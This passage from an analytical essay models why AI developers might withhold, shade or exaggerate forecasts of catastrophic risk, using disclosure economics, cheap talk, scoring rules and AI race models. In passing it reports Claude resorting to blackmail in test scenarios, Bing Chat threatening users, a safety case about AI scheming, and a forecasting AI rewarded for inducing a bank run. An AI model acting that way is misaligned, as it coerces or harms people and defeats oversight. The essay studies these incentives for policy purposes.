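The published forecasts here are all honest, but they are a misleading sample. With a 2-point penalty for publishing, they average 3%, while the true average for all developers is 5%. Someone who averaged every public forecast would underestimate the risk by two-fifths.

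Richarson also reports that Verrecchia later found managers disclose more readily when their information is precise, because withholding precise information hurts the firm more. Forecasts of catastrophe are very imprecise. Suppose outsiders trusted them so little that publishing any figure between 0 and 10% would leave outsiders' belief between 3% and 7%. With a disclosure cost of 2 points, the threshold for publishing falls to 7 − 4 = 3%. No forecast could bring outsiders' belief below that, so no developer would publish.

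These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates of what developers will do. In *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia (2001) calls the disclosure literature an "eclectic commingling of highly idiosyncratic (and highly stylized), economics-based models".

### Claiming not to have an estimate

Managers also withhold information that would be useless to rivals, such as forecasts of annual earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered an explanation that doesn't depend on disclosure harming the company. Outsiders may not know whether a manager has the information, so managers with bad news can stay silent and outsiders can't distinguish them from managers who have no news.

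Return to the developers with risks from 0 to 10%, and make publishing free again. This time, a share *p* of them have never made an estimate. Their average risk is 5%. The others publish if their risk is below *t* and otherwise keep quiet. A developer at the threshold is indifferent when its own risk equals the average among all silent developers:

*t* = [5*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10 − *t*)/10 × (10 + *t*)/2] / [*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10 − *t*)/10].

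This simplifies to *t* = 10 / (1 + √*p*). If half of the developers have no estimate, the threshold is 5.9%, almost the same as with a 2-point penalty for publishing, and about 29% of the silent developers are hiding an estimate. Even if only one developer in a hundred lacks an estimate, developers with estimates above 9.1% can stay silent and be mistaken for the one without.

One company's disclosure can weaken this excuse for the others. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how other banks announced defaults on their loans to developing countries after Citibank did. Waste companies also announced write-offs after a competitor, Chambers Development, wrote off costs of its waste disposal arrangements. If a leading developer published a risk forecast, outsiders might reasonably conclude that its competitors could make one too. If this lowered *p* in the example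 from a half to a tenth, the threshold would rise from 5.9% to 7.6%, and developers with forecasts between those figures would start to publish.

A developer could also choose not to make an estimate. If it can hide a bad estimate, it has no reason to avoid making one. It publishes the estimate if it is below 5.9% and otherwise lets outsiders assume 5.9%, which lowers the risk they assume by 1.7 percentage points on average. But if a law required it to publish any estimate it made, outsiders would know that a silent developer had no estimate and would assume the average, 5%. The developer's own estimate would also average 5%, so making one would gain it nothing on average, and it would do better not to make one if doing so cost anything.

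A law that requires developers to publish their forecasts should therefore also require them to make forecasts. Under the EU Code, a developer can no longer use the excuse that it has no estimate at all, but if it has only described a risk as "unlikely", it can still truthfully say that it has no numerical estimate.

### Clues for rivals

A forecast can reveal something about a model that competitors haven't seen. Suppose a developer had agreed with the forecasters surveyed about the trial with novices, then suddenly raised its own estimate from their 0.2% to 1.3%, the figure they gave for a trial in which half of the novices succeeded. A competitor could guess that the developer's next model was far more useful in a laboratory, but it couldn't be sure, because a failed safeguard could also explain the increase.

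A capability forecast reveals more about a company's models than a probability of catastrophe does, because that probability also depends on safeguards and the intentions of criminals. Commercial secrecy is therefore a good reason to withhold the dates in a safety framework, but a weaker reason to withhold a single estimate of overall risk.

Developers' public commitments usually include an exemption for commercially sensitive information. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) quotes a transparency commitment that exempts anything that would increase risk or reveal "sensitive commercial information" to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. Under the commitment, companies should still give trusted bodies, including their home governments, the details they keep from the public. The exemption is sensible, but each company can decide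 for itself what is disproportionate.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) write in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the code, models and methods behind most leading AI systems were widely available before 2020, and that companies have since become much more selective about what they share.

A secret usually loses value over time, since rivals can test a model themselves once it is on sale. In slides on Verrecchia's model, Zhu suggests that a falling cost of disclosure could explain why firms delay bad accounting news. If the cost in the example fell from 2 points to 1 after a release, developers with forecasts between 6% and 8% would publish, but too late to affect the decision to release.

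### Lawsuits

Lawyers can use a company's own estimate against it, and a good conditional forecast contains the figures they need. Suppose an internal memo gives a 0.1% chance that releasing a model will lead to 100,000 deaths. After a disaster, a lawyer for the victims could multiply the two figures and tell a jury that the company had expected 100 deaths and released the model anyway. If the memo also says an extra safeguard would halve the risk, the lawyer could add that the company had declined to save 50 of those lives.

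Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 appeal decision about the Ford Pinto, as a case in which a company lost after discussing a danger in documents that the other side could obtain. They also quote the legal website FindLaw, which warns that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design flaw may later implicate the company. They conclude that, unless rules require documentation, companies in safety-critical fields have an incentive not to record dangers.

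A written forecast creates legal risk for a company even if it is never published, because courts can order the company to hand over internal documents. Litigation is therefore mainly a reason not to make a forecast, or to make it only in conversation. Publishing adds some risk, because victims' lawyers no longer have to search internal documents for the forecast, and a false public statement can break laws such as SB 53.

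An estimate can also help a defendant. A developer that had forecast a low risk for good reasons, and acted on the forecast, could show that it had been careful. Casper and colleagues want courts to be able to compare a defendant's documentation with that of its competitors. A developer with no estimate would then look careless if at least one competitor had made a serious attempt at one.

### Securities law

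A developer with listed shares, or one preparing to list, also has to consider that American investors can sue over false or misleading statements that matter to a company's value. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies from private lawsuits over many statements about the future. A company can qualify for this safe harbour by labelling the statement as forward-looking and adding meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. It is also protected if the investors can't prove that it knew the statement was false.

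The safe harbour doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, or companies that do not yet file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A developer approaching a stock listing therefore has less protection than one that has been listed for years. The Act's definition of a forward-looking statement centres on financial projections, management's plans and the assumptions behind them. A company could argue that the probability of an epidemic is such an assumption, but a court might not agree. The safe harbour also doesn't stop government enforcement or lawsuits by people whom a model has harmed.

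Staying silent is often legally safer for a company. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court wrote that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose. A company selling shares to the public does have such a duty, since its prospectus must describe the material risks. But it can warn that its models could contribute to serious harm without saying how likely that is. Including a probability would make the warning more useful to investors but, as under SB 53, easier to contradict with an internal memo.

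These risks give a company a reason to choose its words carefully even if its forecast is honest. They are largest for a developer whose internal estimate is much worse than its public statements, and outsiders most need to see that developer's forecast.

### Regulators and the only company to speak

Politicians who oppose AI regulation often point to a lack of evidence. Casper and colleagues quote Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. Several members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. A developer's own forecast wouldn't be experimental evidence, but if a company that had tested the model estimated a 1.5% annual chance of a deadly epidemic, politicians would find it harder to dismiss the danger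 as outsiders' speculation.

Casper and colleagues accept that disclosing information about risks can hurt companies by leading to stricter rules and new liability. They argue that if disclosure persuades lawmakers to act, democracy is working as it should. That answers the public's concern, but a company still has the same incentive to withhold its forecast.

A better reason not to publish a number is that it may be meaningless. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold this view of estimates of the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in all areas), because forecasters have no past data to calibrate against. A developer might sincerely agree. The objection is strongest for catastrophes unlike anything in the past and much weaker for capability forecasts, which the developer will be able to check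 against its next few models. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is withholding a forecast because it distrusts all such numbers or because it dislikes its own result.

The only developer to disclose risks may also look like the riskiest one. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude model had resorted to blackmail in test scenarios, and news stories singled out Claude. Anthropic later reported similar behaviour from competitors' models in such tests. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. According to Casper and colleagues, such a report would not have served the company's public relations.

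This reaction is the opposite of what the unravelling argument predicts. Grossman's buyers assume the worst about a silent seller. Many newspaper readers don't think about silent companies at all. Suppose that half of the audience gives any silent developer a default risk of 1%, while the other half reasons like Grossman's buyers. If publishing is free, the threshold solves

*t* = ½ × 1 + ½ × (*t* + 10)/2, which gives *t* = 4.

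Developers whose forecasts are above 4% stay silent even when publishing carries no direct penalty. With the 2-point penalty used earlier, the threshold drops to about 1.3%. Joint publication would help because readers would see several forecasts together, but the developers with the highest forecasts would have the least reason to join.

### Whether disclosure would speed up the race

Developers can also argue that secrecy serves the public, because revealing what their models can do might push competitors to move faster and skip safety work. Economists have modelled this and found that the effect depends on which information becomes public.

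*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft hosted by GovAI, models a race between two competitors, either companies or states. Each starts with a capability drawn at random from a known range and then decides once how much to invest in safety. Investing more worsens a competitor's performance in the race but lowers the chance of a disaster that harms both. The paper compares cases in which the competitors know neither capability, only their own, or both.

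Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. Competitors that learn they are far apart tend to relax, since the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader little to fear. Competitors that learn they are close may cut corners to get ahead. Which effect dominates depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. In the standard formula for such contests, a lead of one unit in performance gives a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 0.1, and 99% if it is 5.

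In an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, public information was more dangerous than private information when competitors were sufficiently hostile. But that model assumed that even a tiny lead guarantees victory and that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues relax both assumptions and find that public information is more dangerous only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, it usually makes disaster less likely. Their model holds capability fixed from the start and leaves out later reactions, so it suits a single release decision better than several years of competition.

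Secrecy can also make competitors race against a rival who isn't actually ahead. Emery and colleagues argue that the United States put speed ahead of safety when it built the atomic bomb partly because it was uncertain about Germany's progress. The physicist Edward Teller had asked for a delay because he feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. But Emery and colleagues also note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose the war, so better information was not enough to slow it down.

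A newer model comes to a more striking conclusion. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers several developers that choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the future value of all. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the total hazard (roughly, the accumulated chance of catastrophe) by more than a certain hurdle. For *N* racing developers, the hurdle is

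*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning the market, and *π* is the share of the industry's total value that comes from winning it. With three developers, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a shared rule that maximises the developers' joint value, the hurdle is only *r*, or 0.25% a month, because the whole hazard is included and one of the developers will win the market however fast they all move.

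Gan then supposes that every developer publishes all its capability findings at once. They all share the same knowledge, so none can get ahead and the prize term disappears. Each developer's research also moves everyone's arrival date and the shared hazard in the same proportion, so each developer now accounts for the risk it imposes on the others. The hurdle falls to *r*, and self-interested developers slow to the pace of the common rule. In Gan's calibration, the transition from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field would then take 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

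The direction of this result is more credible than its size. Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from another group's illustrative scenario, and also calculates a case that starts from 25%. The model holds safety spending fixed. It leaves out foreign rivals, who would also read the findings, and excludes revenue from customers during the transition from the developers' payoffs. The result also depends on complete and immediate publication, because delays and private research would bring back the advantage of racing.

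Gan's argument also concerns findings, meaning the knowledge needed to build a better model, and a forecast contains very little of that. If a developer announces a 20% chance of reaching its next tier by March, competitors learn that it may be ahead but not how to catch up. The developer keeps its lead, so Gan's reason for slowing down doesn't apply.

In the model, no developer would publish its findings alone. A developer one year ahead of two equally matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize. If it gave away that lead by publishing, all three would be level and its chance would fall to 33%, while its rivals could keep their own next discoveries secret.

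Information about unreleased models can also help competitors trust one another. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is high enough, the firms can keep to a safe pace without government help, but this is harder if each can hide its progress until it deploys a model. Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development, and one firm secretly races while its rival keeps pace with safety research. If the rival takes six months to notice, the racing firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. If it takes twelve months, the lead is worth six months of full-speed work.

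A forecast could shorten this delay if competitors believed it. But a firm that planned to cheat would also publish a reassuring forecast, so publishing would help only if someone checked the firm's internal models. Of the three models, Emery and colleagues' is the most relevant to voluntary forecasts, and it only partly justifies withholding them. If the leaders are close together and a small lead is decisive, announcing an imminent breakthrough could be dangerous. But a forecast of the overall risk, with no date for a new capability, reveals much less about who is ahead.

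### How companies have withheld information about risk

Companies in other industries have faced many of the same incentives, and some did more than stay silent. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to describe four practices that AI companies might copy: influencing which research takes place, controlling who sees the results, shaping how much people trust the evidence, and avoiding any acknowledgement of the risk.

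Casper and colleagues describe how tobacco companies promoted biased science to make the public doubt that smoking was dangerous, and called for more research before anyone acted. They also describe how other industries later used the same approach for acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, helped run such a campaign but later turned against it, calling the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

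The AI cases are milder so far. Microsoft presumably learned why Bing Chat had misbehaved, and its handling of the episode is an example of controlling who sees the results. Casper and colleagues also point to an article calling for evidence-based AI policy. Five of its seventeen authors had ties to AI businesses that were not disclosed in the article. A notice that several authors had unlisted affiliations was added after publication. This was a failure to declare conflicts of interest, and it doesn't show that anyone hid a known danger.

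Not doing the research is the hardest practice to detect. If a developer never asks its staff to estimate the probability of catastrophe, there is no estimate for a whistleblower to leak or a court to demand. Ezell and Bucknall's policy options include requiring companies to carry out experiments, which would address this directly, and widening legal privileges, which could let a company write down a frank estimate without having to give it to opposing lawyers. Such a privilege would encourage more honest forecasts inside companies, but it could also deny the victims of a disaster the best evidence that the company foresaw it.

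## How a forecast loses its information when the forecaster has a stake

The Brier score gives a forecaster reason to report its true estimate only if the forecaster has no other interest in the number. An AI developer usually has several, because regulators, customers and investors will react to the forecast it publishes. When it chooses a number, it has to weigh its expected score against their reactions.

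### How much a developer would shade

Take a developer that believes the probability of a catastrophe is *p* and reports *r*. It has agreed to pay *k* dollars times its Brier score once the outcome is clear. It therefore expects to pay *k*(*r* − *p*)² plus a constant that it cannot change. The report also costs it *C* × *r* through stricter regulation or a worse reputation. Leaving out the constant, it wants to minimise

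*k*(*r* − *p*)² + *Cr*.

Raising *r* slightly changes this total at a rate of 2*k*(*r* − *p*) + *C*. The total is lowest where that rate is zero, so the best report is

*r* = *p* − *C*/(2*k*),

or zero if this is negative.

If *p* is 2%, *k* is $10 million and *C* is $1 million, the developer wants to understate the risk by 5 percentage points. That would put its forecast at −3%, so it reports zero. If it reported honestly, it would expect to pay $196,000 for its score and lose another $20,000 through regulation or reputation. Falsely reporting zero raises the expected payment by $4,000, to $200,000, but avoids the $20,000 loss.

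A stake of $1 million is tiny for a leading developer, since a company worth $1 trillion loses that much when its share price falls by a millionth. *k* always has to be 500 times the stake to limit the shading to a tenth of a percentage point.

Readers who know how much a developer shades its forecast can recover its belief, unless it reports zero. Someone who knew *C* and *k* could add 5 points to a report of 3% and recover the developer's belief of 8%. But every developer that believes 5% or less reports zero, so readers cannot tell these developers apart. A developer that held either of the experts' estimates for an epidemic, 0.3% or 1.5%, would report zero. In practice outsiders would also have to guess *C*, so they could not reliably correct reports above zero either.

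The incentives change when a regulator acts only above a threshold. Abaluck suggests that a risk of human extinction above 10% within a year would clearly require immediate action. Suppose a developer had to report this risk itself, *k* was still $10 million, and a report of 10% or more triggered a pause that cost the developer $1 million. A developer that believed the risk was 9% would report 9%. One that believed it was 30% would report just under 10%, because this adds only $400,000 to its expected score payment. Every developer with a belief between 10% and about 42% would do the same. If the pause cost more than $8.1 million, even a developer certain of extinction would report just under 10%.

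Abaluck avoids this problem by having AI evaluators make the forecasts instead of the company. But the company then has a reason to slant the evidence it gives them, and he expects that some developers might hide information.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, analyses the general problem using a simple example. A mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast chance of rain is too high, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if she rents it. Boutilier proves that no scoring rule can guarantee an honest forecast unless it takes the forecaster's stake into account. If the mayor kept her threshold for moving the ceremony secret, the forecaster would find it harder to know how far to exaggerate. But if he could roughly guess the threshold, he would still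 exaggerate when his true estimate was close to it.

### Penalties that nobody can collect

The calculation so far has assumed that the developer pays whatever the outcome. Most of the penalty for a low forecast falls due only if the catastrophe happens, when the company may be bankrupt and the courts may have stopped working. If nobody can collect the penalty in that case, the developer expects to pay only

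(1 − *p*)*kr*²

for its score. This is smallest at *r* = 0 for any belief short of certainty. The developer doesn't even need a stake in regulation or reputation. If it believes 50% and says so, it expects to pay $1.25 million. If it says zero, it pays nothing when the world survives and nothing when it doesn't.

A partial payment helps in proportion. Let *s* be the share of the penalty that someone could still collect after the event. With no other stake, the developer's best report is

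*r* = *sp* / (*sp* + 1 − *p*).

For small probabilities, a developer's reported risk is roughly its true belief multiplied by *s*, the share of the penalty that can be collected. A developer that believes the risk is 2% reports about 1% if half of the penalty can be collected, and about 0.2% if a tenth can.

Taking a deposit in advance would solve the problem of bankruptcy but not of extinction, because nobody would be left to bear the loss. Whether the penalty fails therefore depends on how catastrophe is defined. A large developer could pay a $10 million penalty after an incident that killed 100 people, which is enough deaths to meet the definitions in the California and New York laws. For an event that killed most of humanity, *s* is zero, and a penalty that depends on the outcome can only encourage developers to report zero risk.

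### What cheap talk can convey

Most public statements about risk carry no direct penalty for being wrong. Economists call such statements cheap talk, and they can still convey some information. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

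Suppose the risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the developer wants outsiders to believe a figure 0.1 below the truth. Outsiders know that it wants this. If they took its figures literally, a developer whose true risk was 0.5 would say 0.4. If they added 0.1 to its figures, it would say 0.3. No way of interpreting exact figures would make the developer report the truth, so it can credibly report only a range.

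A choice between two words works better. Let *a* be the boundary between "low" and "high". Outsiders who hear "low" believe the average of that range, *a*/2, and those who hear "high" believe (1 + *a*)/2. A developer exactly at the boundary has to be indifferent between the words, so the belief it would like to create must lie halfway between the two:

*a* − 0.1 = ½[*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2], which gives *a* = 0.7.

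The developer can convey that its risk is "below 0.7", which outsiders read as 0.35, or "above 0.7", which they read as 0.85. A developer whose risk is 0.75 would like them to believe 0.65. It admits to "above 0.7" because 0.85 is closer to 0.65 than 0.35 is.

The developer can't convey a third level. It is indifferent at every boundary only if each range is 0.4 (four times the developer's bias) shorter than the one below it. Three such ranges add up to 1 only if the top one has a negative length. A less biased developer can convey more levels, as the table shows.

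| How much safer the developer wants to look | Most ranges it can convey | Lowest range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 (nothing) | 0 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 to 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.26 |

With a bias of 0.1, two words reduce outsiders' average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. But the lowest range is always the widest, because outsiders have the most reason to doubt a reassuring message. Even a developer that wants to look only 0.01 safer cannot credibly tell outsiders whether the risk is 1% or 20%. The same pattern holds on a narrower scale. If everyone already agreed that the risk was between 0 and 10%, and the developer wanted to look 1 percentage point safer, the boundary between the two words would be at 7%.

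This is another possible explanation for developers' vague ratings. A company that writes "low" may be unable to say anything more precise that outsiders would believe. There is also always an equilibrium in which outsiders ignore everything the developer says and the developer has no reason to say anything meaningful.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* examines a case between cheap talk and the verifiable disclosures in Grossman's model. Senders can lie, but they lose something by doing so. They exaggerate in the direction that suits them, and those nearest that end of the scale all send the same extreme message, as the developers that report zero do in the earlier example.

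*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which people departed from these models. Senders revealed more than the theory predicts, and some receivers trusted biased messages too much while others discounted them too heavily. A developer's forecast might likewise contain more information than the two-word example allows, since some staff will dislike lying. But a reader who takes a shaded forecast literally ends up worse informed than one who ignores it and relies on independent forecasters.

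### Exaggerated warnings

A developer can also gain from forecasting a higher risk. A warning advertises the model's abilities to customers and investors, and it may lead to rules that hurt competitors more than the developer. If complying with a new rule costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion and 4% for one with $500 million. A developer that warns early may also get to help write the rules, and can recommend the precautions it already takes.

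In the shading formula, such a developer has a negative *C*. If *C* is −$1 million and the other figures are unchanged, a developer that believes the risk is 2% reports 7%. The extra 5 points cost it $25,000 through the score but bring in $50,000. The table compares this developer with one that gains from looking safe and one that has no stake.

| Belief | Report if it gains from looking safe | Report with no stake | Report if it gains from looking dangerous |
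|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 2% | 0% | 2% | 7% |
| 7% | 2% | 7% | 12% |
| 12% | 7% | 12% | 17% |

A reader who doesn't know what a developer wants can't tell whether a forecast of 7% means the developer believes 2%, 7% or 12%. The reader would learn more from a developer known to exaggerate in one direction. In the cheap-talk example, a developer that wants to look 0.1 more dangerous can convey "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", so its reassurances are more precise than its warnings. Outsiders who know a developer's bias can pay most attention when it says something against its interest.

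It is hard to know which way the leading developers are biased. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that they have spent years warning that their technology could become extremely dangerous while their business kept growing. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had achieved an "automated research intern", it both advertised its progress and warned of unresolved safety questions about AI that can help build more powerful successors.

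None of this shows that the warning was exaggerated. A developer that believed its product was powerful and dangerous would say the same things and might also prosper. There are also strong financial reasons to reassure people. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A warning is more believable if the developer acts on it at its own expense, for example by delaying a profitable release, than if the developer only asks others to act.

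### Warnings between two rivals

AI developers have particular reason to suspect a competitor's warnings, since the competitor gains if they slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examines this problem using two competing developers, each with a private early warning system. Each developer decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

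One of its results is a "hysteresis trap", where hysteresis means a delayed response to a change. Both developers fear losing their position in the race, so they set too high a risk threshold for taking action. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce coordinated safety work.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a catastrophe would cost each of two developers $100 billion, and they could prevent it if each spent $1 billion on a safety project. Acting together would be worthwhile once the risk exceeded 1%. But a developer that started first might also lose $9 billion of business to its rival, so it would wait until the risk exceeded 10%, even if its project alone could remove the whole risk. At a risk of 5%, neither would start alone, although both would gain by acting together.

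*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about "warning shots", which are real disasters short of extinction. In its model, the loser of the race gets almost nothing, so a disaster that raises everyone's estimate of the danger does little to reduce the pressure to deploy first. Developers with some beliefs about themselves and their rivals even speed up. A warning shot slows the race only if it is bad enough to change what competitors stand to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to impose liability. Gan likewise finds that restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule.

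These results all come from models and depend on how much a developer loses by slowing down. If customers would wait for a safer product, or the leader had a long lead, the thresholds would be lower. The results still suggest that a believable forecast isn't enough by itself, since neither developer in the example above doubts the 5%.

The ICML paper also finds that a developer can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe. For example, suppose a dangerous model fails a certain kind of test half the time, while a safe model fails it a tenth of the time by accident. A rival that initially sees a 10% chance that the model is dangerous should raise that to 36% after seeing one failure, provided the developer chose the test in advance.

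If the developer instead runs ten such tests, with independent results, it might disclose only one failure. A safe model would fail at least one test 65% of the time, and a dangerous model almost always would, so the rival should raise its probability that the model is dangerous only to 15%. If the rival can't find out how many tests the developer ran, it will also discount a warning from a developer with real evidence, because other developers might select theirs.

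According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. A competitor about to finish a similar model can soon run the same tests and catch an exaggeration, while one two years behind can't. But the competitor best placed to check is also the one most likely to overtake the developer if the developer pauses. The developer therefore has the most to gain from misleading that competitor, which has good reason to be suspicious until it can run the tests.

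The paper also assesses whether developers could game current early warning systems. It offers a simplified procedure for scoring warnings, based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe). That safety case is about AI scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

Easier verification doesn't always help firms stop racing. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) describes a model in which firms decide whether to stop before a disaster. Firms with little trust in one another always race on to disaster, those with a lot almost always stop, and those with intermediate trust may do either. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If both wait, the race continues. More transparency can therefore destroy an agreement to stop early, and only very fast detection restores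 it.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Even an honest developer's forecast can become inaccurate when people act on it. In the expert survey, the two protections against AI-assisted epidemics reduced the estimated annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. If a government imposed both whenever a developer reported a risk of at least 1%, no report would be accurate, because any report of 1% or more would lower the risk to 0.4% and any lower report would leave it at 1.25%. A developer that reported 1.25%, for example, would have a forecast about three times the actual risk.

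A developer that cared only about its Brier score would report exactly 1%, because that is the lowest figure that triggers the protections, and the protections make the outcome easier to predict. Its expected score would be 0.00402, which is better than the 0.01235 it would expect if it reported just under 1%. At $10 million per unit of score, the difference is worth about $83,000. If the protections cost the developer more than that, it would report just under 1% and leave the higher risk in place.

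If the protections do arrive and no epidemic follows, people may treat the forecast as a false alarm, even though it may have prevented the epidemic. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) makes a related point about Ebola. Because different forecasts can provoke different responses, and therefore lead to different numbers of deaths, the forecast that saves the most lives may not be the most accurate one.

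*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that influence what they predict. It treats a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after taking the forecast's own influence into account. In one of its examples, a newspaper's AI predicts how likely a bank is to suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest in this sense, because announcing any one of them leads readers to behave in a way that makes it accurate.

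The Brier score rewards the AI for causing a panic, even though announcing a 10% chance of a run would be best for the bank. If the AI announces 10%, its expected score is 0.09, where lower is better. If it announces that a run is certain, the formula for readers' behaviour gives a 94.6% chance of a run, and the expected score falls to 0.054. The score improves because a nearly certain disaster is easier to predict than an uncertain one.

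Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can fail in this way, even when only one honest forecast exists. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting honestly. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts to a forecast, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. The possible error shrinks as the forecast's influence shrinks, so the problem is small for an academic whose forecasts are ignored and large for a developer whose forecast triggers regulation. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, a scoring rule can be designed to bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired. This is impossible for questions with more than two possible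 outcomes.

A developer can also change the outcome directly. It presumably wouldn't cause a catastrophe to improve its score, but it controls many of the events that could serve as validation questions. Suppose it forecasts a 90% chance of releasing a model by 30 June, and in late June the safety tests are unfinished. Its Brier score will be 0.01 if it releases the model anyway and 0.81 if it waits. With *k* at $10 million, the scoring rule would leave it $8 million better off if it released the model without finishing the tests.

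Developers face the same temptation with capability forecasts. A developer that has predicted it will not reach its next risk tier before 2028 can avoid running the test that would prove it wrong. A separate problem is that employees who know about such decisions could bet on them.

*Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) mentions research on scoring rules that might tempt forecasters into undesirable actions, and calls rules that encourage beneficial actions "principal-aligned". In the release example, an aligned rule would at least have to make skipping the tests unprofitable. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that strictly proper scores fail to deter manipulation, and adds audits to the model. For instance, a court could demand a financial institution's documents to check whether it misreported an economic figure.

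### The branch that never resolves

Conditional forecasts remove the contradiction in the epidemic example. The developer can report a 1.25% risk if the government does not impose the protections and a 0.4% risk if it does. Both figures can be accurate, and the government's decision determines which one applies. If the government imposes the protections and no epidemic follows, the 1.25% forecast was not a false alarm, because its condition was never met.

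Nobody can check a forecast about an action that wasn't taken. As *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains, a decision-maker takes only one of the available actions and sees only what follows from it. Scoring the forecast for the chosen action with an ordinary proper scoring rule is not enough to make the forecaster report the whole set of forecasts honestly.

A developer with a stake in the decision can give a false forecast without being penalized, however large *k* is. Suppose the government will impose the protections only if they would reduce the risk by at least half a percentage point. The developer dislikes them, so it gives its honest forecast of a 1.25% risk without them but falsely claims that the risk would be the same with them. The protections now look useless, so the government doesn't impose them. Only the honest forecast is scored, because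 the false one was conditional on the protections being imposed.

A false forecast carries a risk only if every option has some chance of going ahead. In a decision market, traders forecast the result of each option and the market prices guide the choice. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a 2011 theorem by Chen and colleagues that such a market is strictly proper only if the decision-maker chooses at random and gives every option a probability above zero. The 2021 paper finds that a fixed rule can also work when several forecasters report at the same time, because none of them knows which option the combined reports will select.

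Randomising would be hard to defend here, because a government that believed the protections worked would sometimes have to withhold them by lottery. It could choose the safer option most of the time, but rare checks do little to deter false forecasts unless the penalty rises to compensate. If the government ignored the forecasts and imposed the protections one time in ten, the false figure of 1.25% would have an expected cost to the developer of about $72. Multiplying the penalty by ten would raise this to about $720. The theorem also assumes that forecasters care only about their payments, but this developer has a business to protect.

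Tripwires create a similar problem for warnings. Abaluck's evaluators would forecast the risk if current and planned research continued, and a high enough forecast would trigger a pause. Nobody could then score that forecast, because the research would have stopped. An evaluator that wanted to stop a company could therefore exaggerate the risk without hurting its record. Work would resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period, but the evaluator could keep that forecast high, and nobody could score it either while work remained paused.

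## What insiders do to prediction markets

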